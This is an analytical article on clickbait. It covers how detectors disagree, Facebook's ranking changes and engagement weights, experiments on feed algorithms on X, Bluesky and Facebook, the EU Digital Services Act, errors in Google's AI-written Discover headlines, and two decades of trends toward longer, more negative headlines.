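Requiring all four detectors to agree is a strict test. Pairs of detectors agreed on 64% to 78% of the headlines. Corrected for chance, their agreement (kappa) was about 0.2 to 0.5, similar to that between human annotators. The two detectors that agreed most were trained on labels people had assigned to individual headlines. The other two were trained on labels based on the publisher's reputation, and they agreed with each other on only 64% of the headlines.

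Molina and colleagues' figures imply that the four detectors flagged about 72%, 74%, 60% and 60% of the headlines as clickbait. All four flagged the same 37% of headlines, and at least one flagged 90%. The headlines were chosen for their style, so these figures don't describe the news as a whole, but the range shows how much an estimate can depend on the detector.

Different definitions and samples add to the spread in results. Annotators classed 24% of the Webis posts and 53% of the Croatian headlines as clickbait. Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point* describes another study, which classed 18% of headlines as "rage bait" and 14% as "information bait". Someone who counted only headlines that withhold information as clickbait would report less than half as much of it as someone who counted both types.

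Even a detector that gets the overall total right can overstate clickbait at publishers that use little of it and understate it at those that use a lot. In the example of 1,000 posts, Zhou's detector would flag 217, close to the true 240, because its false alarms partly cancel its misses. With the same error rates, it would flag 11% of posts from a publisher whose true rate was 5%, and 37% from one whose true rate was 50%.

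Detector errors can also distort measured changes over time. If ordinary headlines began to use more numerals and exclamation marks, the detector might wrongly flag 12% of them, up from 8%. Measured clickbait would then rise from about 22% to 25%, even if the true rate stayed at 24%.

*Interrupted time series analysis of clickbait on worldwide news websites, 2016-2023* (2024) relies on a single detector with 93% accuracy on its test data. Even a sample as large as the 451 million headlines in the thesis *Large-scale news headline quality analysis* can't correct this kind of error, because a detector repeats the same mistakes throughout the sample. Researchers would need human labels for new samples from different years and publishers to measure how the detector's errors had changed.

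## Facebook's action against clickbait, and the evidence on engagement ranking

In August 2014, Facebook took its first measure against clickbait. It began ranking posts lower if readers clicked on them and came straight back, without using a clickbait detector. El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, admitted that Facebook's own ranking had been part of the problem, because teasers got a lot of clicks and the feed showed heavily clicked posts to more people. Yet when Facebook surveyed users, 80% of the time they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

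### From reading time to a list of phrases

The 2014 update's two signals were how long people stayed away from Facebook after following a link, and how the number of clicks compared with the number of likes, comments and shares. In an invented example, a teaser with 2,000 clicks and 20 likes or comments gets one reaction per hundred clicks, while a plain headline with 1,000 clicks and 50 likes or comments gets five. Facebook took a low ratio like the teaser's as a sign that readers were disappointed.

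Both signals can penalise good journalism. Digiday objected at the time that the first could hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently, since a reader checking a vote count may return to Facebook in ten seconds. The second favours articles that people want to discuss, which may not include a useful guide to filling in a tax form. In April 2016 Facebook refined the first signal by predicting how long each user would spend on an article after clicking (Fortune, 2016), but it still treated longer visits as better.

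People kept complaining about clickbait, so in August 2016 Facebook added a classifier that analysed the headlines themselves. *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) describes how staff labelled tens of thousands of headlines by asking whether each one withheld information needed to understand the article's subject, and whether it exaggerated enough to mislead. Software then found phrases common in the clickbait headlines and rare in others, much as a spam filter does with email.

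One of Facebook's examples, "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!", was misleading because apples were only bad for people who ate too many every day. Staff could tell this from the article, but a phrase filter, like other style-based detectors, can't detect it.

The 2016 penalty applied to Pages (the public profiles of publishers and other organisations) and web domains that consistently posted clickbait, and Facebook lifted it when they stopped. A newspaper that posted an occasional teaser could escape it, so Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017), in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*, scored individual posts as well. They also split the classifier in two, one for headlines that withhold information and one for headlines that exaggerate, because Facebook had found that it could detect each better separately. "When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…" withholds what she saw, while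 a headline calling ginger tea the secret to everlasting youth states its claim in full but exaggerates it. Such headlines have little in common for a single classifier to detect. By the end of 2018 Facebook had extended the penalties to ten more languages.

### Whether the demotions worked

Facebook predicted in 2016 and 2017 that most Pages would see no significant change and that those relying on clickbait would lose distribution. Its announcements give no figures for how much reach those Pages lost or how much less clickbait users saw. Facebook could have measured both by switching off its clickbait penalty for a random group of users and comparing their feeds with everyone else's.

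Upworthy, the usual example of a site that Facebook brought down, lost much of its audience before Facebook announced the clickbait demotion in August 2014. Business Insider had reported that February that Upworthy's monthly audience had fallen by almost half since November. An earlier ranking change, in December 2013, fits the dates better. But November had been an exceptionally good month for Upworthy, and one site's traffic before and after a change can't show what caused the fall. Readers may also have tired of the style, since click rates were falling in Upworthy's own headline tests, on pages where Facebook didn't choose the headlines.

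The claim that Facebook's penalties reduced clickbait therefore relies on the company's own account. The claim that they ruined Upworthy relies on timing, but the penalties and Upworthy's decline did not coincide very closely.

### Meaningful social interactions

In 2014 Facebook used likes and comments to check whether a click was worthwhile. In 2018 it made them much more important in their own right. According to internal documents described by Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, users commented, liked and reshared less during late 2017, and that December the company planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the feed would prioritize posts that started conversations. It would show less from publishers, because Mark Zuckerberg considered reading news too often "just a passive experience", Nieman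 Lab reported.

The metric gave each kind of interaction a number of points. In the internal documents that The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained, a like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Leaving out the adjustments and reshares, a post's expected score is

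*S* = *L* + 5*R* + 30*C*,

where *L*, *R* and *C* are the predicted numbers of likes, reactions and significant comments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people see an explanation of the city budget, and it gets 40 likes, two reactions and one comment. It scores 40 + 10 + 30 = 80. A post headed "Cyclists are ruining this city" gets only 10 likes, but also 12 reactions and eight comments, so it scores 10 + 60 + 240 = 310. The score would be the same if all eight comments were insults.

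Clicks don't count in this simplified sum. A teaser that people open and then forget would score poorly, so the new metric may have worked against clickbait while favouring provocative posts.

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about this. The Journal reported that a BuzzFeed list of 21 things almost all white people have supposedly said had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti said that videos, self-care articles and posts about animals had trouble reaching people. A list like this can deliver everything its title promises, so it isn't necessarily clickbait in Ben Smith's sense.

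Political parties in Europe complained too. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. These accounts come from organisations that had reason to blame Facebook for what they chose to post. They are still useful because they describe how people who write for the feed responded to the change, which few experiments can capture.

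Facebook's data scientists wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. They also warned that misinformation and violent content were far too common among reshares. Outside evidence is weaker. Nieman Lab described a 2019 report that found divisive topics had risen and angry reactions dominated many pages, but it also described a 2017 report that had already found hyper-political publishers especially good at making readers angry.

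A Facebook spokesperson replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No", and said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. That is true, but the data scientists had made a much narrower claim about which posts the ranking favoured.

Facebook was already giving emoji reactions extra weight before it introduced the new metric. Since 2017, it had counted each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Staff proposed a lower weight in 2019, but the company rejected the proposal at the last moment and did not cut the weight to one and a half likes until 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. Lars Backstrom,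 a Facebook vice president, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is close to Goodhart's law.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, use a mathematical model to explain why such weights matter. In their model, people with extreme views like and share more than moderates do. A platform that gives more weight to likes and shares therefore gives more weight to extreme users' tastes and shows their preferred posts to everyone, which increases misinformation and polarisation. This wouldn't happen if moderates liked and shared as much as everyone else.

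Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since changed its treatment of news more than once. Its Content Distribution Guidelines, first published in 2021, listed clickbait links among the posts it demotes. That year it also began reducing political content in the feed, but in January 2025 it announced that it would rank political posts from accounts people follow much like other posts, using signals such as likes and views. Neither the guidelines nor the announcement gives any weights, so outsiders can't work out how a news link with a teaser headline would now rank against one with a plain headline.

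### The audit of Twitter

The Facebook documents can't show how a feed would have looked without engagement ranking. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared feeds with and without it on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and, at the same moment, the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Each participant then rated both sets of tweets in random order, without being told which feed each tweet came from.

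People choose whom to follow, so someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts even in a chronological feed. Only the difference between the two feeds is due to the ranking, and the table gives that difference in standard deviations (SD).

| Participants' judgement | Algorithm compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
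| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that about 68% of the algorithm's tweets were angrier than the typical chronological one. By the same measure, readers would have wanted only about 52% of the algorithm's tweets, and 43% of its political tweets, more than the typical chronological one. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm on, even though it was worse than the chronological feed at choosing the political tweets readers said they wanted.

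Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed.

The drawback was that the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Readers had in effect asked for fewer attacks on their own side, and the feed contained fewer of these, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more tweets from their own side, which removed most of the drawback.

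The analysis was exploratory and covered about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether people would have enjoyed it or left Twitter sooner. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

An audit of X suggests that a feed can diverge from what its users value. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users to state their values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They compared the users' values with those in the posts using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from the accounts users followed, but −0.15 for what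 the algorithm promoted from those accounts.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the result. People liked and reposted things that matched their values, but the match was much weaker for replies, and slightly negative for Democrats, perhaps because people reply to posts to argue with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that weight, replies would have carried about two-thirds of the total if all other engagement had been likes. The explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The analysis of personal engagement covered 961 actions by 149 people, which implies about 65 replies.

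The researchers also built an extension that reorders a feed according to the user's stated values. Epstein acknowledged in a Stanford University account (2026) that it could show people little beyond what already matches their tastes, a drawback that Milli and colleagues had measured.

### Experiments on real feeds

Audits show which posts a ranking selects, but not how using it for weeks affects people. The largest early experiments, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Their feeds changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change.

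Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a possible reason. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as at Meta, but switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Neither change affected how much warmer people feel towards their own party than towards the other (*affective polarisation*).

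New users of the algorithm had started to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they later returned to the chronological feed. If earlier exposure works the same way, switching an algorithm off will not reveal its effect, because that effect will persist. The people in the two comparisons may also differ, because those on the chronological feed had actively chosen it.

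On X in 2023, news outlets had to worry more about whether people would see their headlines than about how they were worded. News outlets supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, where entertainment accounts and political activists both had larger shares.

Researchers could build the rankings themselves on Bluesky, a smaller network. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment in which William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Its users thought their network was more hostile to the other party, but how much they posted, liked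 and shared didn't differ significantly. The third feed limited the influence of very active and toxic accounts. It reduced outrage, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two other experiments, which kept X's algorithm but rearranged the posts it chose. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week, they moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

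Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and argue that any effect would be small, but their figures make that less certain. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw, against 0.74% in the control group (38% lower), and liked 4.15%, against 4.96% (16% lower). These differences could be due to chance in a study with 1,256 participants, but losing a third of reshares would certainly matter to a platform.

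A longer test gives a better idea of how changing the ranking affects use. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months. Taken together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 degrees on the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X.

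The effect on polarisation is tiny, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If the ten were independent and none had really changed, there would still have been a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Luck is less likely here because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the size of the effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. Changing the feeds had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

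One of the five rankings tested whether better news in the feed would make people better informed. It added articles from 95 credible outlets, matched to each person's interests, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. Polarisation fell by 0.044 SD, but the survey detected no improvement in people's scores on questions about the news, and their ratings of the platforms fell by more than average.

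### From ranking posts to wording headlines

A feed algorithm chooses among posts by different people on different subjects, so it can replace a budget story with an insult, whereas a headline scorer is limited to the story it is given. This may be why the effects differ so much in size. The engagement ranking on Bluesky raised outrage and political content by between a third and four-fifths, while one more negative word in an Upworthy headline raised clicks by 2.3%.

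The two systems also learn from different behaviour. Twitter's ranking strongly favoured anger, which fits Robertson and colleagues' suggestion that anger matters more for sharing than for clicking. So the Twitter audit isn't evidence that a model trained on clicks will write angry headlines. A publisher would have more reason to worry about that if it trained the model on shares or comments.

The gap between what people respond to and what they say they want does carry over to headlines. Milli and colleagues measured both for the same people and tweets. No headline study discussed so far has done the equivalent. The Yale team's evaluators, for instance, were not the readers whose clicks had trained the model. A similar audit of headlines would record which ones people click, then ask the same people which they were glad to have seen.

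Ranking can also affect headlines indirectly, because publishers write for the feed. Most of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people, too few to change what a newspaper finds worth publishing. They miss the effect that Peretti and the Polish party described, and may underestimate the effect of changing everyone's feed. Facebook's clickbait penalties may also have had their main effect indirectly, by discouraging publishers from writing clickbait headlines.

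### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, regulates these rankings without banning engagement as a goal. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in plain language the main criteria that determine what users see and why some count more than others. A platform that offers several rankings must let users switch between them easily. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one ranking that isn't based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict such things as a person's interests.

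A chronological feed meets that requirement, but so would a list of the posts with the most clicks overall, which would reward clickbait as much as a personalised feed does. The option may also have little effect on most people. Three-quarters of the X users Gauthier and colleagues recruited were on the default algorithmic feed, and those who left it kept following the accounts they had followed and kept their opinions.

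Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess each year whether their systems, including their rankings, endanger public debate, elections or the freedom and variety of the media. They must then reduce the risks they find, for example by changing the ranking. Article 40 gives approved researchers access to platform data to study those risks, which could make an audit possible without asking hundreds of people to install a browser extension. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

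The Act doesn't mention clickbait. It also doesn't treat a newspaper as an online platform when it publishes its own articles, so a publisher that uses a click-trained model to write headlines for its own site has no duty under these provisions to explain how the model chooses them.

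## Google's AI-written headlines for publishers' stories

Since late 2025, Google has put AI-written headlines on publishers' stories in Discover, the personalised news feed that opens when someone swipes right on the home screen of a Samsung Galaxy or Google Pixel phone. It has also tested rewritten headlines in its search results. Facebook's penalties changed which headlines people saw but left the wording to publishers. Baidu's researchers published the reward they used to train their headline writer, but most of what is known about Google's system comes from short statements to journalists.

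### How a test became a feature

On 2 December 2025, the technology site The Verge was the first to report that Google Discover was showing headlines of about four words that the publishers hadn't written (Hollister, 2025, *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense*). A Google spokesperson called this "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users" and said the company was changing "the placement of existing headlines", which was a strange description because the wording was new.

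Seven weeks later, Google told The Verge that the headlines belonged to a feature it had launched the year before. The feature combines an AI-written overview of a topic with a picture and links to related stories. Google said the headline reflects information from several sites and "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline" (Hollister, 2026, *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*).

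Google calls these items "trending topics", but CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) reports that they look like ordinary headlines and often link to just one story. Hollister found that they also used the publisher's picture. A reader would have little reason to think that anyone but the publisher had written them.

By January, Google had relaxed the four-word limit. Hollister was seeing less blatant clickbait and more of the publishers' own headlines, though Google often cut those short.

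In March 2026, The Verge reported that Google had also changed some of The Verge's headlines in search results. Google described this test as "small and narrow", and Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* compared that wording with Google's early description of the Discover headlines. The outcome has so far been different from Discover's, as Google told CJR in April that it had no plans to roll out the search feature, though it would run similar experiments. Any eventual launch "would not be using a generative model", according to a statement in 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI*.

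Google has changed titles in search results for years, using rules that pick text from elsewhere on the page or from links to it. An analysis of more than 80,000 page titles, cited by Search Engine Journal, found that Google had changed 61% of them. In the test, Google went further and wrote new text. One Verge headline joked that Microsoft was renaming Copilot in typical Microsoft fashion. Google replaced it with "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again", a phrase that appeared nowhere in the article.

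### What the replacements got wrong

The table shows four replacements in Discover, using examples from Hollister, 9to5Google and The Decoder. Longer headlines appear only in part.

| Story | Publisher's wording | Google's headline | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's programmers (The Verge) | "How Microsoft's developers are using AI" | "Microsoft developers using AI" | Compression |
| An AMD graphics card (Wccftech) | "Outsells The Entire NVIDIA RTX 50 Series On Popular German Retailer" | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" | Sensation |
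| The Steam Machine, Valve's games computer (Ars Technica) | "looks like a console, but don't expect it to be priced like one" | "Steam Machine price revealed" | Error |
| Wireless phone chargers (9to5Google) | "Don't buy a Qi2 25W wireless charger hoping for faster speeds" | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" | Error |

The Microsoft headline lost the word "How", which had promised an explanation. What remained was true but hardly news.

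Shortening made the AMD headline sensational. The story reported that one German shop had sold more AMD cards than Nvidia cards in a single week. The headline left out the shop, so it reads as if AMD had released a card that beat Nvidia's.

The Steam Machine headline was false, since Valve hadn't announced a price. It was also clickbait in Ben Smith's sense, because anyone who opened the article to learn the price would be disappointed. The charger headline was false too. 9to5Google wrote that faster chargers rarely make much difference, but Google's headline claimed that they slow older phones down.

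A worse error followed in January 2026, when Discover showed the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" with a link to a PCMag article. The article had raised that claim to reject it, explaining that the Commerce Department had dropped its proposed restrictions only because another agency's action made them redundant. An article that debunks a claim has to repeat it, so a system that looks for prominent statements without following the argument can easily pick the wrong one.

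Other mistakes seem to come from mixing stories. One item introduced a 3D display technology from the company Leia but linked to a TechRadar article about a different company. This fits Google's account that the headlines draw on several sites, but it isn't much of a defence, because a headline that is true of one story can still be false of the story it links to.

These examples don't show how often the headlines are wrong. Most come from one journalist's phone. Hollister picked them because they were bad, and accepted that others, such as "Origami model wins prize", were fine. Hollister also disclosed that The Verge's parent company is suing Google over its advertising business. Still, anyone can compare the headlines with the articles, and Google's replies confirmed that the feature existed.

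### Whether predicted clicks guide the wording

Google's only claim about the Discover feature's success is that it "performs well for user satisfaction". In its statement, Google gave no figure and didn't say whether it measured satisfaction through surveys, how often people return to the feed, or something else. The company declined The Verge's request for an interview. The claim covers the whole feature, including the overview and links, so it doesn't show that people prefer Google's headlines to the publishers'.

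Satisfaction is also a poor test of accuracy, because someone who reads a false headline that the United States has reversed its drone ban, and scrolls on, may be satisfied with it.

Google said the Search test was aimed at "better matching titles to users' queries and facilitating engagement with web content". The second aim comes close to wanting more clicks. But Google hasn't said that it trains the headline writer on clicks or uses a headline scorer to choose among drafts. There is no public evidence that predicted clicks guide the rewriting in either product.

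Some of the rewrites look like the opposite of click optimisation. In the publisher's origami headline, a 14-year-old had won a prize for "origami that can hold 10,000 times its own weight". Google removed both numbers and most of the words, although numerals and longer headlines attracted clicks at Upworthy. A writer trained on Upworthy's results would have had little reason to make that change. This is weak evidence against click optimisation, because Discover has different readers and the early headlines had to be very short.

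The case is therefore mainly about who controls a headline. It is only indirectly relevant to click prediction. It shows that careless summarising can produce a misleading headline such as "Steam Machine price revealed" without a model trained on clicks, so finding more clickbait in a feed wouldn't prove that someone had optimised for clicks.

### Google's rules for everyone else

Google has long told publishers to keep clickbait out of Discover. Its earlier guidance, quoted in Search Engine Land's *How to show up on Google Discover*, prohibited "misleading or exaggerated details in preview content", including titles, and withholding crucial information. Facebook's staff looked for similar faults when they labelled headlines in 2016. The Decoder pointed out that Google's AI often wrote the kind of headline that Google's rules forbid.

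On 5 February 2026, two weeks after calling the AI headlines a feature, Google began changing how Discover ranks articles. Google (2026) said the change was partly aimed at "reducing sensational content and clickbait". Search Engine Land (2026) reported that it was the first update Google had announced for Discover alone. It initially covered English-language users in the United States. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revises Discover Guidelines Alongside Core Update* reports that Google also reworded its guidance, which now tells publishers to "avoid clickbait and similar tactics to artificially inflate engagement".

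Discover also had a problem with clickbait written by people. In January, Hollister found a Screen Rant headline there that Google had not reworded, "Star Wars Outlaws Free Download Available For Less Than 24 Hours". The offer, explained halfway down the article, was a single copy from the game's publisher, open only to people in the UK. An update that pushes such articles down the feed could help readers. But the update Google described changes which articles appear, so it wouldn't correct a false headline that Google had put on a sound article.

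Slides from Google show Discover using signals that Search developed against "AI slop", or low-quality AI-produced material, according to *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026). But an internal roadmap, reported four days earlier in *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026), describes an AI-driven feed that could tell people about events nobody has written about. Some items in such a feed would have no publisher's headline to replace.

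### What publishers object to

Jim Fisher, who wrote the PCMag article about drones, told The Verge that Google should use the headline that people wrote. If Google needs something else, he said, publishers already supply summaries for search engines.

Publishers also worry that readers will blame them for Google's mistakes. Discover showed a notice, "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", but only after readers tapped "See more". MobileSyrup (2025) pointed out that the notice didn't specify whether AI had written the headline, the summary or both. The rewritten search results had no notice. Louisa Frahm, who runs search strategy at ESPN, warned that misrepresenting facts in this way would damage audiences' trust over the long term.

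Hollister mainly objects to publishers losing control over their headlines, an objection that would apply even if every AI-written headline were accurate. He compares Google to a bookshop that replaces the covers of the books on display. A publisher can spend hours testing headlines, but that work does little good if a platform then shows readers a different one.

The AI headlines could have a large effect on publishers' traffic because publishers get much of it from Discover. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers in which Discover's share of their Google traffic rose from 37% to about 68%. This doesn't show that the AI headlines have reduced visits. A dull headline, or an overview that leaves readers with no need to open the article, may reduce them, while a false but exciting headline could increase them.

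Google could run a headline test comparing its wording with the publisher's. It told CJR that it runs tens of thousands of experiments on live traffic every year, but it hasn't published such a comparison for the Discover headlines. It has replied publicly that the feature helps people "click through and explore content on the web".

### Opting out, and the legal cases

In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers leave its AI search features without losing their search ranking (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). Google introduced a setting that covers AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results, and "AI Overviews in Discover", according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. By July the setting had begun to reach accounts outside the UK.

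The Discover headlines appear above AI-written overviews, so a site that opts out should stop appearing under those headlines. This is an inference, because Google's help page, *Search generative AI control*, doesn't mention headlines. The site would also lose any links and visits from the AI features. The setting doesn't appear to cover rewritten titles in ordinary search results, and Google's documentation doesn't offer publishers a way to opt out of those.

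Publishers can't yet tell what they would lose by opting out. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* reported in August that Google's data on its AI features covered impressions but not clicks. The CMA requires Google to supply click data, and most of those measures start in December 2026. Google must also let publishers opt out page by page by March 2027. Competition researchers Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies argue that an opt-out won't protect publishers' businesses.

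The main court cases concern AI summaries, not headlines. In March 2026 an American judge dismissed an antitrust suit in which two small publishers accused Google of monopoly power over search, CJR reported. Google also escaped an antitrust case over its AI summaries in the autumn, although the judge expressed sympathy for publishers who were losing money, according to AppleInsider's *Judge gives Google legal permission to steal content for AI summaries* (2026). White's *Google AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) noted in November that five organisations had complained to the European Commission about AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

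A German ruling is more relevant to a headline like the one about drones. The court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and Google is challenging the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). The court didn't rule on headlines, but if its reasoning is upheld and extended to them, Google could be liable for the ones its AI writes. Even then, a mistake about drone policy may not harm any particular person or company enough for them to sue.

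## How headlines and newsrooms have changed

News headlines at both respected newspapers and tabloids have become longer, more negative, and closer in style to Upworthy's since 2000. It is much less certain that click measurement caused these changes, because newspapers moved online, social media spread, and the events in the news changed over the same years.

### Two decades of headlines

*The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) analysed about 40 million English-language headlines. About 9 million came from The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times of India and ABC News in Australia, and covered roughly two decades. The rest came from a collection that has sampled news sites in 20 countries since 2010.

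The researchers used software to count words, identify grammatical features and classify each headline as positive, negative or neutral. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on Upworthy's headlines and on the titles of 2.3 million scientific preprints. On many features, news headlines were closer to the scientific titles at first and closer to Upworthy's by the end.

Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word a year, or about five words over two decades. Verbs, pronouns and question words such as "why" became more common. In 2000, roughly half of The New York Times' headlines were noun phrases, such as "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers". That share fell steeply as more headlines were written as full sentences. News headlines also became more negative, while scientific titles became more positive.

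Nickl and colleagues compared quality outlets with tabloids using ratings from Ad Fontes, a company that grades news sources for reliability. The higher-rated group included The Guardian, The Wall Street Journal and Al Jazeera, and the lower-rated group included the Daily Mail, The Mirror and the New York Post. The trends in the two groups hardly differed. Political leaning mattered more, with negative headlines and full-sentence headlines increasing most at right-leaning outlets. The comparison left out the outlets with the worst ratings, so we can't tell from it whether those changed faster.

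None of these measures compares a headline with its article, so they can't show whether headlines have become more deceptive, and they don't directly measure whether headlines withhold information. One of the older Guardian headlines in the study is "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt". An invented modern version, "Shell may sell its Nigerian oil fields after years of spills, executives say", is longer, has verbs and is a full sentence, so it would count as a move towards Upworthy's style even though it gives readers more information than the original.

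The Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, a press release about the study, says the researchers argue that publishers word headlines for clicks, with the resulting headlines "effectively becoming clickbait". Nickl and colleagues are more cautious in the study itself, where they write that they can only speculate about the processes behind the trend.

### Anger and fear in American headlines

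In *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022) used language models to label 23 million headlines by sentiment and emotion. The headlines were published by 47 popular American outlets between 2000 and 2019. Over that period, the share of headlines expressing fear rose by 150%, anger by 104%, sadness by 54% and disgust by 29%, while the share with no particular emotion fell by 30%. Headlines became more negative at both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, but those at right-leaning outlets were more negative throughout.

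The finding that headlines have become more negative overall is more reliable than the figures for particular emotions. When people labelled a sample of headlines as positive or negative, the model agreed with them 75% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (80%). For emotions, the model agreed with people only 39% of the time and people agreed with one another 36% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven categories.

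Rozado and colleagues argue that these errors average out over hundreds of thousands of headlines a year. They simulated trends, added errors at the model's measured rates, and found that yearly averages still recovered most of the trends. But this works only if the error rates stay the same from year to year, as with clickbait detectors. They could change with headline style, since a model might well detect anger more easily in a full sentence than in a short phrase.

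*Breaking the News* (2015) found that most of the headlines it studied were negative, but that the amount of negative news was generally constant over time. It was published too early to cover the second half of the 2010s, when negativity was rising faster than it had before 2010, according to Rozado and colleagues.

### What else could explain the trend

Nickl and colleagues measured how each feature changed with the year of publication. This alone doesn't show that click measurement caused the changes, because many other things that could affect headlines changed at the same time.

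Web headlines don't have to fit a column as print headlines do, so they can run to two sentences. Articles in The New York Times also got longer, which suggests that the extra space is part of the reason headlines did. Journalists' beliefs about the web may matter as well. Nickl and colleagues cite an experiment in which journalists made headlines longer when rewriting them for online readers, although the extra length didn't affect clicks.

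Competition for attention could also explain the trend, but it doesn't always lengthen titles. As the market for English novels grew in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, their titles shrank from long descriptions to short ones like *Emma*.

Social media is harder to separate from click measurement because it also gave publishers numbers. Rozado and colleagues found that negativity in headlines began to rise faster around 2010. They point out that Facebook added its like button and Twitter its retweet button in 2009, and that publishers began testing headlines on a large scale soon afterwards. The timing suggests a connection, but twenty yearly averages can't date a change precisely. Anger in headlines was already rising by 2008, during a financial crisis and before either button existed.

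Neither study compared headlines with the events they reported, so worse news could account for some of the negativity. Nickl and colleagues found the same general trends across the sections of The New York Times, which means a shift from sport to war coverage doesn't explain them. But the news within a section could also have become worse.

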